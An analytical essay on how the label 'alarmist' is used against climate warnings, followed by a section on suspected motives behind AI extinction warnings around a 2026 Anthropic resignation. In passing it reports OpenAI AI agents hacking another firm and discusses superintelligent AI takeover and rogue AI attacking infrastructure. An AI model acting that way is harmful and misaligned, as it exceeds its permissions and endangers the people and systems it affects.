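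A critic can call coverage "alarmist" without disputing any fact in it. In *New Report Reveals Media’s Climate Alarmism Irks Readers*, Hoffman (2021) discusses Feldman and Hart's experiment on the phrase "climate emergency" and advises news organisations to "tone down the alarmist climate coverage" because it puts readers off. Hoffman does not identify any false statement in that coverage. The article also says that alarmist phrasing makes people less engaged, but it quotes Feldman and Hart's finding that the choice of term had no effect on engagement.

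### From 1972 to "climate porn"

Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, searched major newspapers for "alarmist" and "alarmism". The earliest use she found in relation to climate change was in *The Christian Science Monitor* in 1980 (*Moderation impossible?*, Nerlich, 2013). Critics had made similar complaints around 1972 about *The Limits to Growth*, a report that used computer models to warn of the consequences of endless economic growth.

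The word "alarmist" first appeared in a headline about the climate in February 1989, when *The Washington Post* published "I'm not being an alarmist about the greenhouse effect" by the climatologist James Hansen. He was answering another climatologist, Patrick Michaels, who had written in the same newspaper a month earlier about a "climate of fear".

The two men did argue about facts. According to Hansen, Michaels had said that the temperature records hid a large bias towards warming, a claim other scientists could check. But Michaels had his own complaint about being dismissed. He quoted Al Gore, then a senator, as saying that people who took the contrarian view for the sake of balance were "hurting our ability to respond". Gore's remark also judges the speakers, and it gives listeners no more reason to examine their evidence than the word "alarmist" does. In February 2013 Nerlich came across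 new articles by Hansen and Michaels, published within days of each other, that repeated much of the 1989 exchange.

Some early critics attributed the supposed exaggeration to a hidden motive. Jacques and Dunlap (2025), in *Foundations of climate change denial*, analysed 108 books that rejected climate science, the latest from 2010. One from 1989 called scientists "charlatans" and "armageddenists". Another, from 1991, said that environmentalists opposed industry and progress, and so made the problem look "as bleak as possible, regardless of the scientific soundness".

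People who accepted climate science also used the word "alarmist". In *Warm Words*, written for a think tank that wanted to encourage greener behaviour, Ereaut and Segnit (2006) examined how the British talked about climate change. They reviewed about 600 newspaper and magazine articles, along with advertisements, broadcasts and websites, and sorted the language into "repertoires", or familiar ways of talking about a subject. They judged the "alarmist" repertoire the most common. It presented climate change as "awesome, terrible, immense and beyond human control", and they found it in newspapers of all political leanings and in the government's own campaigns.

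Ereaut and Segnit used "alarmist" to describe a style marked by extreme words, an urgent tone and the imagery of disaster films, so a true sentence could be alarmist. They objected that readers would feel helpless, or might even enjoy the thrill, which they called "climate porn". This was an informed guess, because they studied texts rather than readers. The later megastudy by Vlasceanu and colleagues gives it mixed support, since the doom message reduced tree planting but increased sharing.

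Ereaut and Segnit also identified a repertoire that they called "settlerdom", in which people speak for "the sane majority" against "the doom-mongers". They thought it was immune to scientific argument. People who talk like this dismiss climate change as too fantastic to be true, so more evidence of danger makes it sound more fantastic. Ereaut and Segnit found this repertoire mostly in the right-wing popular press and suspected it was common in pubs.

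*Warm Words* covered much more than "climate porn", including criticism of campaigns that told people to save the planet by switching off lights. But the phrase got most of the attention, as the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2006) noted in *The missing repertoire*. Two years later Risbey examined whether words such as "catastrophic" were consistent with the evidence, and found that on balance they were. So by 2008 a sentence could be alarmist in Ereaut and Segnit's sense but merely alarming in Risbey's. Someone who hears a report called "alarmist" can't tell which sense the critic means.

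### How often critics attack the speaker

Computers have since made it possible to count these accusations. Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, collected 255,449 documents that 20 conservative think tanks and 33 contrarian blogs published between 1998 and 2020. Volunteers labelled tens of thousands of paragraphs by hand, and the researchers used these to train a program that classified about 4.6 million more. It sorted claims into five groups:

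- global warming is not happening
- humans are not causing it
- its effects will not be bad
- solutions will not work
- climate science and the climate movement are unreliable

The last group includes the claim that the movement is "unreliable/alarmist/corrupt".

In the early 2000s the think tanks mostly questioned models and data. Coan and colleagues found a clear turn in 2005 towards accusing scientists, campaigners, journalists and politicians of alarmism, bias, hypocrisy, conspiracy and corruption. These accusations first peaked in 2006 and 2007, around the time Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out and Gore and the UN's climate panel won the Nobel Peace Prize. They peaked again in late 2009 and early 2010, after someone stole and published climate scientists' emails ("Climategate").

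Nerlich found that newspapers' use of "alarmism" and "alarmist" peaked at almost the same times, so the pattern was not limited to think tanks. The second peak also coincided with the highest reading in the Gallup series, but the stolen emails could have caused both.

The results surprised one of the researchers, Cook (2021), who writes in *How machine learning holds a key to combating misinformation* that he had spent 15 years correcting myths about the science, such as the idea that the sun is causing the warming. Those myths turned out to be the least common kind of claim, and attacks on scientists and their science were the most common, especially on the blogs. Since 2008, the think tanks have spent more of their effort arguing that climate policies are harmful or useless.

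Personal attacks are even more common on social media. *Augmented CARDS* (Rojas, Algra-Maschio and colleagues, 2024) applied an improved version of the program to five million tweets about climate change from the second half of 2022. It classified an average of 15.5 percent of each day's tweets as contrarian. About 40 percent of the contrarian tweets attacked climate scientists, campaigners or other people associated with the cause, and about 20 percent alleged a conspiracy. These figures suggest that about one in 16 climate tweets attacked such people.

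Politicians speaking in public seem to prefer other arguments to the charge of alarmism. Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, studied three decades of speeches in the US Congress. Over a third of the contrarian claims were about the cost of climate policies. But accusations of alarmism rose sharply in 2009, when Congress was debating a bill to limit carbon emissions.

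The counts are approximate. When Coan and colleagues tested their program, it found only 61 percent of the paragraphs that attacked the movement, and 22 percent of the paragraphs it flagged did not attack it. The category also covers much more than accusations of alarmism, since it includes a tweet about a campaigner's private jet.

The volunteers recorded what each paragraph claimed without judging whether it was true. A blogger who correctly pointed out that a campaigner had exaggerated would count towards the total, and so would one who invented the accusation. The figures therefore show that critics talk about the speaker a great deal, but not how often they are unfair.

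### Whether the attacks succeed

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) tested how much such attacks influence people. They gave 439 American students a series of scientific claims, each from a named researcher. In one, a Dr. Martinez said that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. The claims were invented or obscure so that the students wouldn't already have an opinion. Some appeared alone and others came with a sentence of criticism. The students rated each claim on a six-point scale, with instructions to judge whether it was true and not what they thought of the researcher.

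Barnes and colleagues repeated the experiment with 199 adults from across the United States. The table shows how much each criticism lowered the average rating.

| Criticism of Dr. Martinez | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had no control group | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| He fabricated data in this research | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| He fabricated data in an earlier paper | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The powder's maker pays him as a consultant | −0.59 | −0.83 |
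| His university has very low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Colleagues think he is sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the evidence to do more damage than criticism of the person, but the first four criticisms did not differ significantly from one another. The last two had no significant effect. People evidently cared about Dr. Martinez's honesty and whom he worked for, but cared little about claims that he was bad at his job.

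The result for the earlier paper is the most relevant to labels because it shows readers carrying a judgement over from one claim to another. Fabricating data in one study does not make the next study false, but readers marked the new claim down at least as much as when the fabrication was in the new study itself. Their distrust is reasonable up to a point, since someone who has cheated once may cheat again and most readers cannot inspect the data.

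The experiments did not test the word "alarmist", and its effect probably depends on how people understand it. If they take it to mean that a scientist exaggerates to win grants, it may be effective, because accusations about motives worked in the experiments. Accusations about competence did not, so the label may have less effect on people who take it to mean that the scientist is nervous and has poor judgement. This difference may explain why critics so often mention research funding along with alarmism. A 2010 book that Jacques and Dunlap analysed says that "too many science grants and personal reputations" depend on alarmist predictions.

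There are other reasons for caution. The participants read each criticism as an undisputed fact, and in the two cases of fabrication it came from an official investigation. In public arguments, the accusation usually comes from an opponent, and the scientist or an ally can answer it. Many people already have firm opinions about climate change, but not about foot powder. Barnes and colleagues measured belief in the claim, not trust in the scientist, so they did not test how long the damage lasts.

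A better test of the label would show all participants the same forecast from one scientist. One group would read that critics call her an alarmist, another that critics say her forecast goes beyond her data, and a third would read no criticism. Everyone would then judge a second forecast from her on an unrelated subject. If the label makes people dismiss later claims without considering them, the first group should trust the second forecast less than the other groups do.

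### Scientists who hold back

The label may also change what scientists are willing to say. Hansen, who in 1989 had denied being an alarmist, argued in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007) that "scientific reticence" was hindering communication about the possible collapse of ice sheets. Ice sheets respond slowly, so by the time the evidence satisfied everyone, it might be too late to prevent a large rise in sea level. He proposed that leading scientists hear the evidence and quickly write a report in plain language.

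Hansen thought the reticence might come from the scientific method itself, which teaches people to doubt their results. Brysse and colleagues give a similar explanation for what they call "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that the norm of restraint leads scientists to demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. They also suggest that scientists may understate the threat because they fear that contrarians will accuse them of exaggerating it.

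Critics often quoted the climatologist Stephen Schneider as saying that scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios" and make little mention of their doubts. In the full passage, Schneider was describing a conflict between a scientist's duty to include every caveat and the need to get public attention in a few seconds of broadcasting. He concluded that each scientist must find a balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both." Critics who leave out that ending can present the quotation as an admission of alarmism.

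Lewandowsky and four colleagues, including Risbey and Oreskes, described how this kind of pressure could affect scientists who don't believe the accusations at all. In *Seepage* (2015) they propose three mechanisms:

- Stereotype threat: people who fear confirming a bad stereotype of their group change their behaviour to avoid it. A scientist who keeps hearing that climatologists are alarmists may choose the milder of two accurate words.
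- Pluralistic ignorance: people misjudge what others think because a minority is loud. Scientists may come to believe that their own view is less common than it is.
- The third-person effect: people assume that a message influences others more than themselves. Scientists may therefore make concessions to an argument that they think has persuaded everyone else.

Lewandowsky and colleagues use as their main example the supposed "hiatus" in global warming, a period of apparently slower warming that contrarians presented as evidence that warming had stopped. They argue that scientists who adopted the word gave the idea more support than it deserved.

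Emphasizing uncertainty is also a poor way to reassure people. In a summary on his blog Shaping Tomorrow's World, Lewandowsky says that greater uncertainty should make us worry more. Suppose the damage from warming is proportional to the square of the temperature rise. If we know the rise will be 3 degrees, the damage is 9 units. If it is equally likely to be 1.5 or 4.5 degrees, the average rise is still 3 degrees, but the average damage is (2.25 + 20.25) ÷ 2, or 11.25 units, because the higher rise adds more damage than the lower one avoids.

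Scientists disagreed about the paper. In *Voices from the climate community on “seepage”*, Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University says the results "strike a chord with me", while Lewandowsky replies to a long critique by Richard Betts of Britain's Met Office. It is hard to prove that outside pressure caused any particular choice of words. Climatologists might have studied a slowdown simply because they wanted to understand it, and used its common name so that others would know what they meant.

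*A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* reports that climate scientists face "relentless" criticism from politicians, the media and people who deny climate change. In *Climate Denial Takes a Toll on Scientists—and Science*, Lewandowsky told Inside Climate News that hate mail and complaints to scientists' employers are common. He thinks that scientists are already reticent and that the prospect of being called alarmists makes them more so.

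### Predictions that ran high

If scientists systematically understate the danger, their predictions should usually turn out too mild. Brysse and colleagues reviewed earlier projections, especially those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and concluded that they had been about right or too low. In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, Gavin Schmidt (2019) is unconvinced and gives examples of scientists who made dramatic predictions without much basis.

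| Prediction | What happened | Error | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 1990: temperature | It rose less than predicted | Too high | Brysse and colleagues |
| IPCC, 2001: sea level rises less than 2 mm a year | It rose 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 | Too low | Brysse and colleagues |
| Models in the IPCC's 2007 report: Arctic summer sea ice | It shrank much faster | Too low | Brysse and colleagues |
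| Two Arctic researchers: sea ice about to disappear in the 2010s | It did not disappear | Too high | Schmidt |
| Keenlyside and colleagues, 2008: imminent global cooling | Warming continued | Too low | Schmidt |

The table includes two errors about Arctic sea ice, in opposite directions. The models that the IPCC relied on underestimated how fast the ice would shrink, while two individual researchers overestimated it by extending a curve without a physical reason to expect it to continue. Brysse and colleagues and Schmidt could therefore both be right. A large panel that has to agree on every sentence may lean towards caution while some of its members, or scientists outside it, make bold predictions on their own, and journalists can report whichever they find more interesting.

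A reader signing as Stefan makes much the same point in a comment under Schmidt's article. He thinks few scientists make dramatic predictions, because doing so risks ridicule from colleagues, public attacks and a loss of credibility. He adds that writing by consensus favours the minimum everyone can accept.

Even if official projections tend to be too low, fear of the label may not be the cause. Another commenter, Urs Neu, points out that scientists are reluctant to estimate what they can't yet simulate. Frozen soil in the Arctic, for example, holds about 1,672 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere. Brysse and colleagues report that the IPCC's projections up to that time had left out the greenhouse gases this soil could release as it thaws. That omission would make the projections too low whether or not scientists feared being called alarmist.

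The record is also too limited to settle the question. Brysse and colleagues relied on a handful of earlier analyses, some of which used the same data, and their comparisons end in 2012. The 1990 report predicted too much warming, while later reports were more accurate on temperature but often too low on sea level. That could mean that scientists became more cautious as accusations of alarmism multiplied, or that their models of temperature improved faster than their models of ice.

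Schmidt notices that "reticent" can work as a label too. Someone who believes in an unlikely catastrophe can dismiss every scientist who disagrees as too timid to admit the truth. The scientists can hardly disprove this, since a timid person would also deny being timid. His example is a sudden release of Arctic methane large enough to seriously affect the global climate. Schmidt rules it out because there isn't enough methane and because the Arctic has been warmer in the past without anything similar happening, and critics can check both reasons whether or not they think he is timid.

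### When the charge is fair

Some critics of catastrophe talk, including the geographer Mike Hulme, accept climate science. Hulme's *The conquering of climate* places today's fears in a long history of ideas about climate. It notes that early work on warming by carbon dioxide, by Svante Arrhenius in the 1900s and Guy Callendar in the 1930s, generally associated it with harmless or even pleasant consequences. The tone of the subject has changed a great deal since then, partly because scientists have learned more about the damage, but Hulme's history suggests that culture also influences how frightening a given amount of warming sounds.

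Exaggerated warnings also do harm, even when they are sincere. Schmidt calls dwelling on impossible catastrophes "a massive drain of mental energy and focus". The expired forecasts that Rode and Fischbeck collected give critics plenty of real examples. A rule against ever calling a claim alarmist would protect these mistakes along with accurate warnings.

A fair critic should be able to name the claim being criticised, including any probability or condition the speaker attached to it. A modest rise in sea level would refute "the sea will rise by two metres" but not "the sea could rise by two metres". In his article, Hoffman objects to a tone instead of naming a claim. Critics who cut Schneider's remark short also fail this test, because they object to something he did not say.

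The critic should then say what evidence the claim exceeds. Schmidt does this when he explains that the two Arctic researchers had extended a curve with no physical basis. The charge could be wrong, but the researchers could answer it, for instance by supplying a mechanism. It also applies to only one prediction. To call the researchers themselves alarmists, a critic would have to show that they often go beyond the evidence, counting the claims that held up as well as those that did not.

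Finally, the critic should apply the same standard to reassurance. Several of the books that Jacques and Dunlap analysed would do badly on this test:

- A book from 1982 said that carbon dioxide either cools the Earth or has no effect on the climate.
- A 1991 book said that a warmer climate would be a better one, and that nobody needed to prepare for any harm yet.
- A book from 2010 claimed "irrefutable scientific evidence" that temperatures were not rising.

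Each of these reassurances went at least as far beyond the evidence as the forecasts of an ice-free Arctic did. People will conclude that experts always exaggerate if they remember only the failed warnings, or that experts always understate the danger if they remember only the failed reassurances.

The tests apply just as well outside the climate debate, for example to "doomer", a common name for people who warn that AI could cause human extinction. But it is much harder to judge whether a claim goes beyond the evidence when the danger has no precedent.

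## Suspected motives behind AI extinction warnings

When people can't check a warning against the evidence, they often ask why the speaker is giving it. Extinction warnings are public claims that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans. People constantly question the motives behind them because many of those who give them work for the companies that build AI.

### Knowledge bias and reporting bias

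In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published an experiment on two ways a speaker can mislead. A speaker with a knowledge bias has a distorted view of the facts, perhaps because of their background. A speaker with a reporting bias may see the facts clearly but won't report them accurately, perhaps to please an audience.

In the experiment reported in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978), participants read about a small town whose main employer had to change how it disposed of waste. A major change could put the company in financial trouble, and a gradual one could permanently pollute the river. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech supporting the environmental side. Some participants knew about his past ties, which were to either industry or environmentalists. Others knew his audience, which was either company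 workers or a group of environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

The lawyer was less persuasive when he said what participants expected. They thought he was sincere but biased if his past explained his position, and insincere if his audience explained it. When he argued against his old allies, or told company workers what they didn't want to hear, neither his past nor his audience could explain the speech, so participants gave more weight to the possibility that the facts had convinced him.

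Bayes' rule shows why it is sensible to consider a speaker's motives when judging a warning. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a product is dangerous. An employee who would profit from a scare might warn 90 percent of the time if the danger is real and 60 percent of the time if it isn't, so a warning should raise the listener's estimate only to 14 percent. An employee who would lose by speaking might warn 30 percent of the time if the danger is real and 3 percent of the time if it isn't, so a warning should raise the estimate to 53 percent. Much of the argument about AI companies is over whether the speaker stands to gain or lose by giving the warning.

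Arguing against one's own interest does not always make a speaker more persuasive. Wood notes that earlier studies sometimes failed to find this effect, and suspects that it disappears when listeners find the speaker's position extreme. They may then refuse to believe that facts could lead anyone to that position, and look for some other bias to explain it. Many people find the claim that AI may kill everyone extreme.

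Scientists also worry that recommending a policy will make them look biased. *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (Kotcher, Vraga and colleagues, 2017) tested this by showing Americans one of six statements from a fictional climate scientist, ranging from plain information to support for a specific policy. Participants found him just as credible when he called for strong action on climate change, or for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, as when he only gave information. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility* (dana1981, 2017) quotes the researchers' conclusion that scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate. But the climate scientist Simon Donner, in a commentary quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), warned researchers not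 to take the result as "a green light" to say anything they like.

Perceived motives may explain why some advocacy harms the advocate's credibility. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues varied the subject and the scientist's recommendation. They found that the effect on credibility depended partly on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or persuade it. In both experiments, the speaker was a scientist with no product to sell. The results are encouraging for a professor who calls for AI regulation, but they provide little evidence about how people judge an employee of an AI company.

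### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI, and accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he thought their safety work inadequate for companies under such pressure to compete, but did not call it fake. In Mills (2026), *Scoop*, he says he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but expected the race to force companies to "cut corners".

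Coxon also tried to preempt the charge of reporting bias. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote. He added that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he heard the same people express fear.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, putting the chance at over 10 percent within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for superintelligence. Another team leader, Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees at AI developers were generally more concerned. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, and set out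 how the company would continue developing AI.

Some readers, but not all, took all this as sincere alarm. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes two common readings of Hubinger's post, as a terrible communications blunder or as fear marketing a few weeks before Anthropic was due to go public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion.

Reading the warning as a blunder makes sense because insiders and outsiders hear such numbers differently. Inside an AI laboratory, a p(doom) of 10 percent (a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe) can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology. Axios compares its effect on outsiders to hearing Boeing's head of safety announce before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Hubinger may have thought he was repeating what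 his colleagues had said for years.

### Why this warning spread

Other people had left AI companies over safety without attracting nearly as much attention.

| Post on X | Reported views |
|---|---|
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | 169 million in a week |
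| Evan Hubinger replies to Coxon | 37.2 million in about two days |

The figures for Leike and Sharma come from Lichtenberg's Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Coxon's comes from a copy of the post in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026). Lichtenberg also mentions Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and a July 2026 open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development. Politicians reacted faster to Coxon than to any of these. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell".

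Lichtenberg's main explanation is timing. When Hinton resigned, ChatGPT was five months old and most people were still marvelling at it. By September 2026 many Americans were angry about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. In one poll 64 percent said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and in others at least 71 percent opposed having one nearby. Governors from both parties had moved to pause or restrict construction.

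The backlash probably helped, since people who already dislike an industry may be readier to share bad news about it. But it can't easily explain everything. Sharma's resignation in February 2026, just as opinion on data centres was turning, got about a million views. Higher electricity bills also don't make extinction more plausible. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, emphasises events that made AI itself look more powerful, such as OpenAI solving the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics and its AI agents hacking another firm, Hugging Face. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, add that OpenAI's leaders had described AI as entering a frightening phase only days earlier.

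The messages also differed more than Lichtenberg suggests. He calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but in the sentence he quotes, Leike complains that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone by 2030, and a current employee put a number on a similar fear. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal beforehand, according to Lambert.

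Lichtenberg's other explanation is an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible when they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. A small early advantage, such as a repost from a popular account, can therefore grow into a huge one. Cascades can spread true claims as well as false ones, so Coxon's reach is no evidence that he was more credible than Hinton. The explanation is hard to test, because almost any viral post could fit it.

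Reach is a poor measure of trust too. A view only means that a post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several views, yet Lichtenberg writes as if over 100 million accounts had endorsed the warning. Fewer than one in 200 views of Coxon's post led to a like, and some people who saw it were presumably laughing at it. Polls taken after the episode are better evidence of what the public believed.

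### "Doomer" and "criti-hype"

The word "doomer" usually implies a knowledge bias. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, calls Coxon a "long-time AGI doomer" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task). Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear is heartfelt, but argues that Coxon held it before joining the companies and that an organised movement helped him publicise it.

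If Goertzel is right about the timing, the resignation gives less evidence about what is happening inside the laboratories, because Coxon was already afraid before working there. The planned publicity is a weaker objection. Someone who thought humanity might end within five years would want as many people as possible to know, and would probably contact a newspaper first. Goertzel's account also weakens the marketing charge, since a campaigner who already feared Anthropic's technology before joining would be a strange choice to promote its shares.

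"Criti-hype" more often implies a reporting bias. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Such criticism advertises a technology's power, because saying that a product could destroy civilisation also tells the audience that it must be extraordinarily capable.

Several critics have applied the idea to Coxon and Hubinger, but they disagree about whether anyone is being dishonest. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, suspects dishonesty and describes criti-hype as "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism". Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), has no doubt that the two men mean what they say. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, thinks such warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends it, because they make AI sound powerful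 enough to handle routine work such as email.

This disagreement matters because Seymour and Serazio make a claim about the effects of warnings, while Jones also makes one about the motives behind them. A sincere and accurate warning can raise a share price. If a geologist warns that a mountain contains enough uranium to poison a valley, mining companies may take an interest, but that is no reason to doubt the geologist. Serazio agrees that the risks could be real. His argument supports scepticism about the companies' motives only if they warn because of the commercial benefit.

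Suspicion about motives has lowered Jones's trust in the people issuing warnings. When he hears of a new catastrophe, he writes, he has no idea "whether it's actually catastrophic or whether an IPO lurks around the corner" (an IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public). When the companies ask for regulation, he starts to suspect they want rules too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. He still takes seriously the risk that a rogue AI could build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, and he worries that inflated predictions distract from those dangers.

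Jones's evidence that the industry cries wolf is mixed. It includes Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would soon disappear and Elon Musk's promise to put a man on Mars. Those failures may be good reasons to distrust Gates on spam and Musk on Mars, but they were not Hubinger's failures. Hubinger's estimate also covers ten years, and only one month had passed when Jones wrote.

Five months before Coxon resigned, Kayser-Bril (2026) argued in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives talk about future catastrophes so that politicians will pay less attention to present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decisions, Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with tobacco companies, whose executives responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. In March 2023, for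 example, executives including Musk called for a pause in training more powerful models while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and none of them then paused.

The executives' failure to pause is good evidence that they put competition first. It is weaker evidence of a plan to distract regulators, because an executive who feared extinction but expected rivals to continue might also carry on. Kayser-Bril considers a secret agreement unlikely and suggests that the executives noticed how well the story worked. Researchers could test the charge of distraction by checking whether politicians who hear more about extinction do less about present harms. They might do more, if fear of extinction makes them keener to regulate AI in general.

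### Whether insiders are good judges

A person can be honest about AI and still be wrong. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects that journalists assumed the people making the technology must know best. He thinks the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe it. Lambert, who is closer to the industry, similarly writes that many employees of the leading companies are out of touch and work with "a religious energy", and that this distorts their forecasts.

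Insiders have relevant knowledge. They see models before the public does, and Lambert admits that many of them foresaw AI's progress better than he did. But predicting that a model will soon write good software is different from predicting that it will kill eight billion people. The second prediction also depends on biology, war and how governments respond to an attack, which researchers don't learn about by training models.

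AI companies may also attract people who already take the danger seriously, since someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has little reason to join a company founded to make it safe. This makes Marks's observation about senior staff hard to interpret. They may be more worried because they know more, or because the people who already took the danger most seriously joined earliest and so had the most time to be promoted.

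In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, accepts Coxon's account of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, because Coxon worked with them. But he rejects the forecast of human extinction. He argues that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how it would kill every human, and he says he has never seen a sophisticated attempt to do so.

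Marcus also defends Coxon against personal attacks, including lies about how long he worked at Anthropic and claims, made without real evidence, that he was a Democratic operative. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, in a reply that Osterhout reproduces, was surprised that Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". Mills reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and he had worked at OpenAI before that. In the foot-powder experiments, accusations about a scientist's motives lowered belief in his claim, so false rumours like these could make people less likely to believe Coxon's forecast. The rumours have no bearing on whether the forecast is right, which Marcus disputes.

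Marcus is harsher about doomers as a group. He thinks a decade of their warnings has mainly made the leading AI companies richer, because investors put in billions more after each one. The companies did raise a great deal of money in that decade, but their models also improved and their revenues grew. Marcus does not show how much less they would have raised without the warnings.

### Replies to the marketing charge

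One reply is that the worry is older than the companies. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that people would need to keep a very intelligent machine under control, and Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. OpenAI's founders gave fear of extinction as part of their reason for starting the company in 2015. So the companies did not invent the idea to sell chatbots, although they could still have found it useful for that later.

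Some people with much less to gain share the concern. Hinton no longer works for an AI company, and told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Many of them worked at universities. Other academics, including Ball's source Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, reject the whole way of discussing the subject. Still, the worried academics show that people can reach this view without owning shares, so it is not only a sales pitch.

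Resigning also costs money. Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before they own any of the shares in their pay, and Coxon left two months before that. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. A commentary in Fortune (2026) praises him for this but criticises him for telling the public so little about what to do. Coxon still has a financial interest in AI because he owns shares in OpenAI. But if he had wanted to make money from Anthropic's share sale, waiting two months would have been much easier.

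Giving up shares to resign is good evidence that someone is sincere but poor evidence that they are right, since people have given up far more for beliefs that turned out to be false. In the terms of the 1978 experiment, it reduces the suspicion of reporting bias but not of knowledge bias. Hubinger can't use this reply because he kept his job. His best defence is that he said his company has no plan to make its future product safe, which an employee writing an advertisement would be unlikely to add.

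### Warning while continuing to build

AI companies add to suspicion about their motives by warning about AI while continuing to build it. Suppose Amodei believes that the chance of catastrophe is 12 percent if Anthropic stops and less careful rivals take the lead, and 10 percent if it carries on. He would have a reason to warn people about AI and keep building it. If he cared only about money, he would also keep building it, and might warn people because the warnings make the product sound impressive. The public can't tell which motive he has because his behaviour would be the same in both cases.

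Marks says that AI developers in general keep developing AI because of commercial incentives and because they think they are racing against less responsible companies. A person could easily have both motives, and may not know which is stronger. The race argument is also convenient because, as Seymour points out, it turns the danger into a reason to do what is profitable. That reason becomes stronger as the rivals seem more frightening.

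Outside critics who want everyone to stop building AI act in line with their own advice, unlike companies that warn of extinction while building it. These critics can still benefit from alarm through book sales and donations, and Marcus estimates that doomers have attracted perhaps close to a billion dollars in funding. Insincere warnings mislead people whoever makes them, but a company that makes them has also asked people to trust it with the technology.

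Some critics doubt that money is the main motive. Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argues in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing their riskiest agents with almost no effect on expected revenue. He guesses that they continue because of an ideology in which superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it. This is an accusation of knowledge bias, and if it is correct, the warnings are sincere.

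### Whether bankers wanted less alarm

The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear*, published online in June 2026, claims in its headline that the companies' bankers wanted the fear toned down before the share sales. That claim conflicts with the suspicion that extinction talk sells shares, because if it did, the bankers should welcome it.

The evidence for this is thin. The article names no bank or banker. It attributes the request to unnamed investors, who supposedly asked founders in private to stop terrifying customers, and credits this information to Newport. The site also belongs to a business that produces marketing content. The claim is a second-hand rumour until a banker or investor confirms it.

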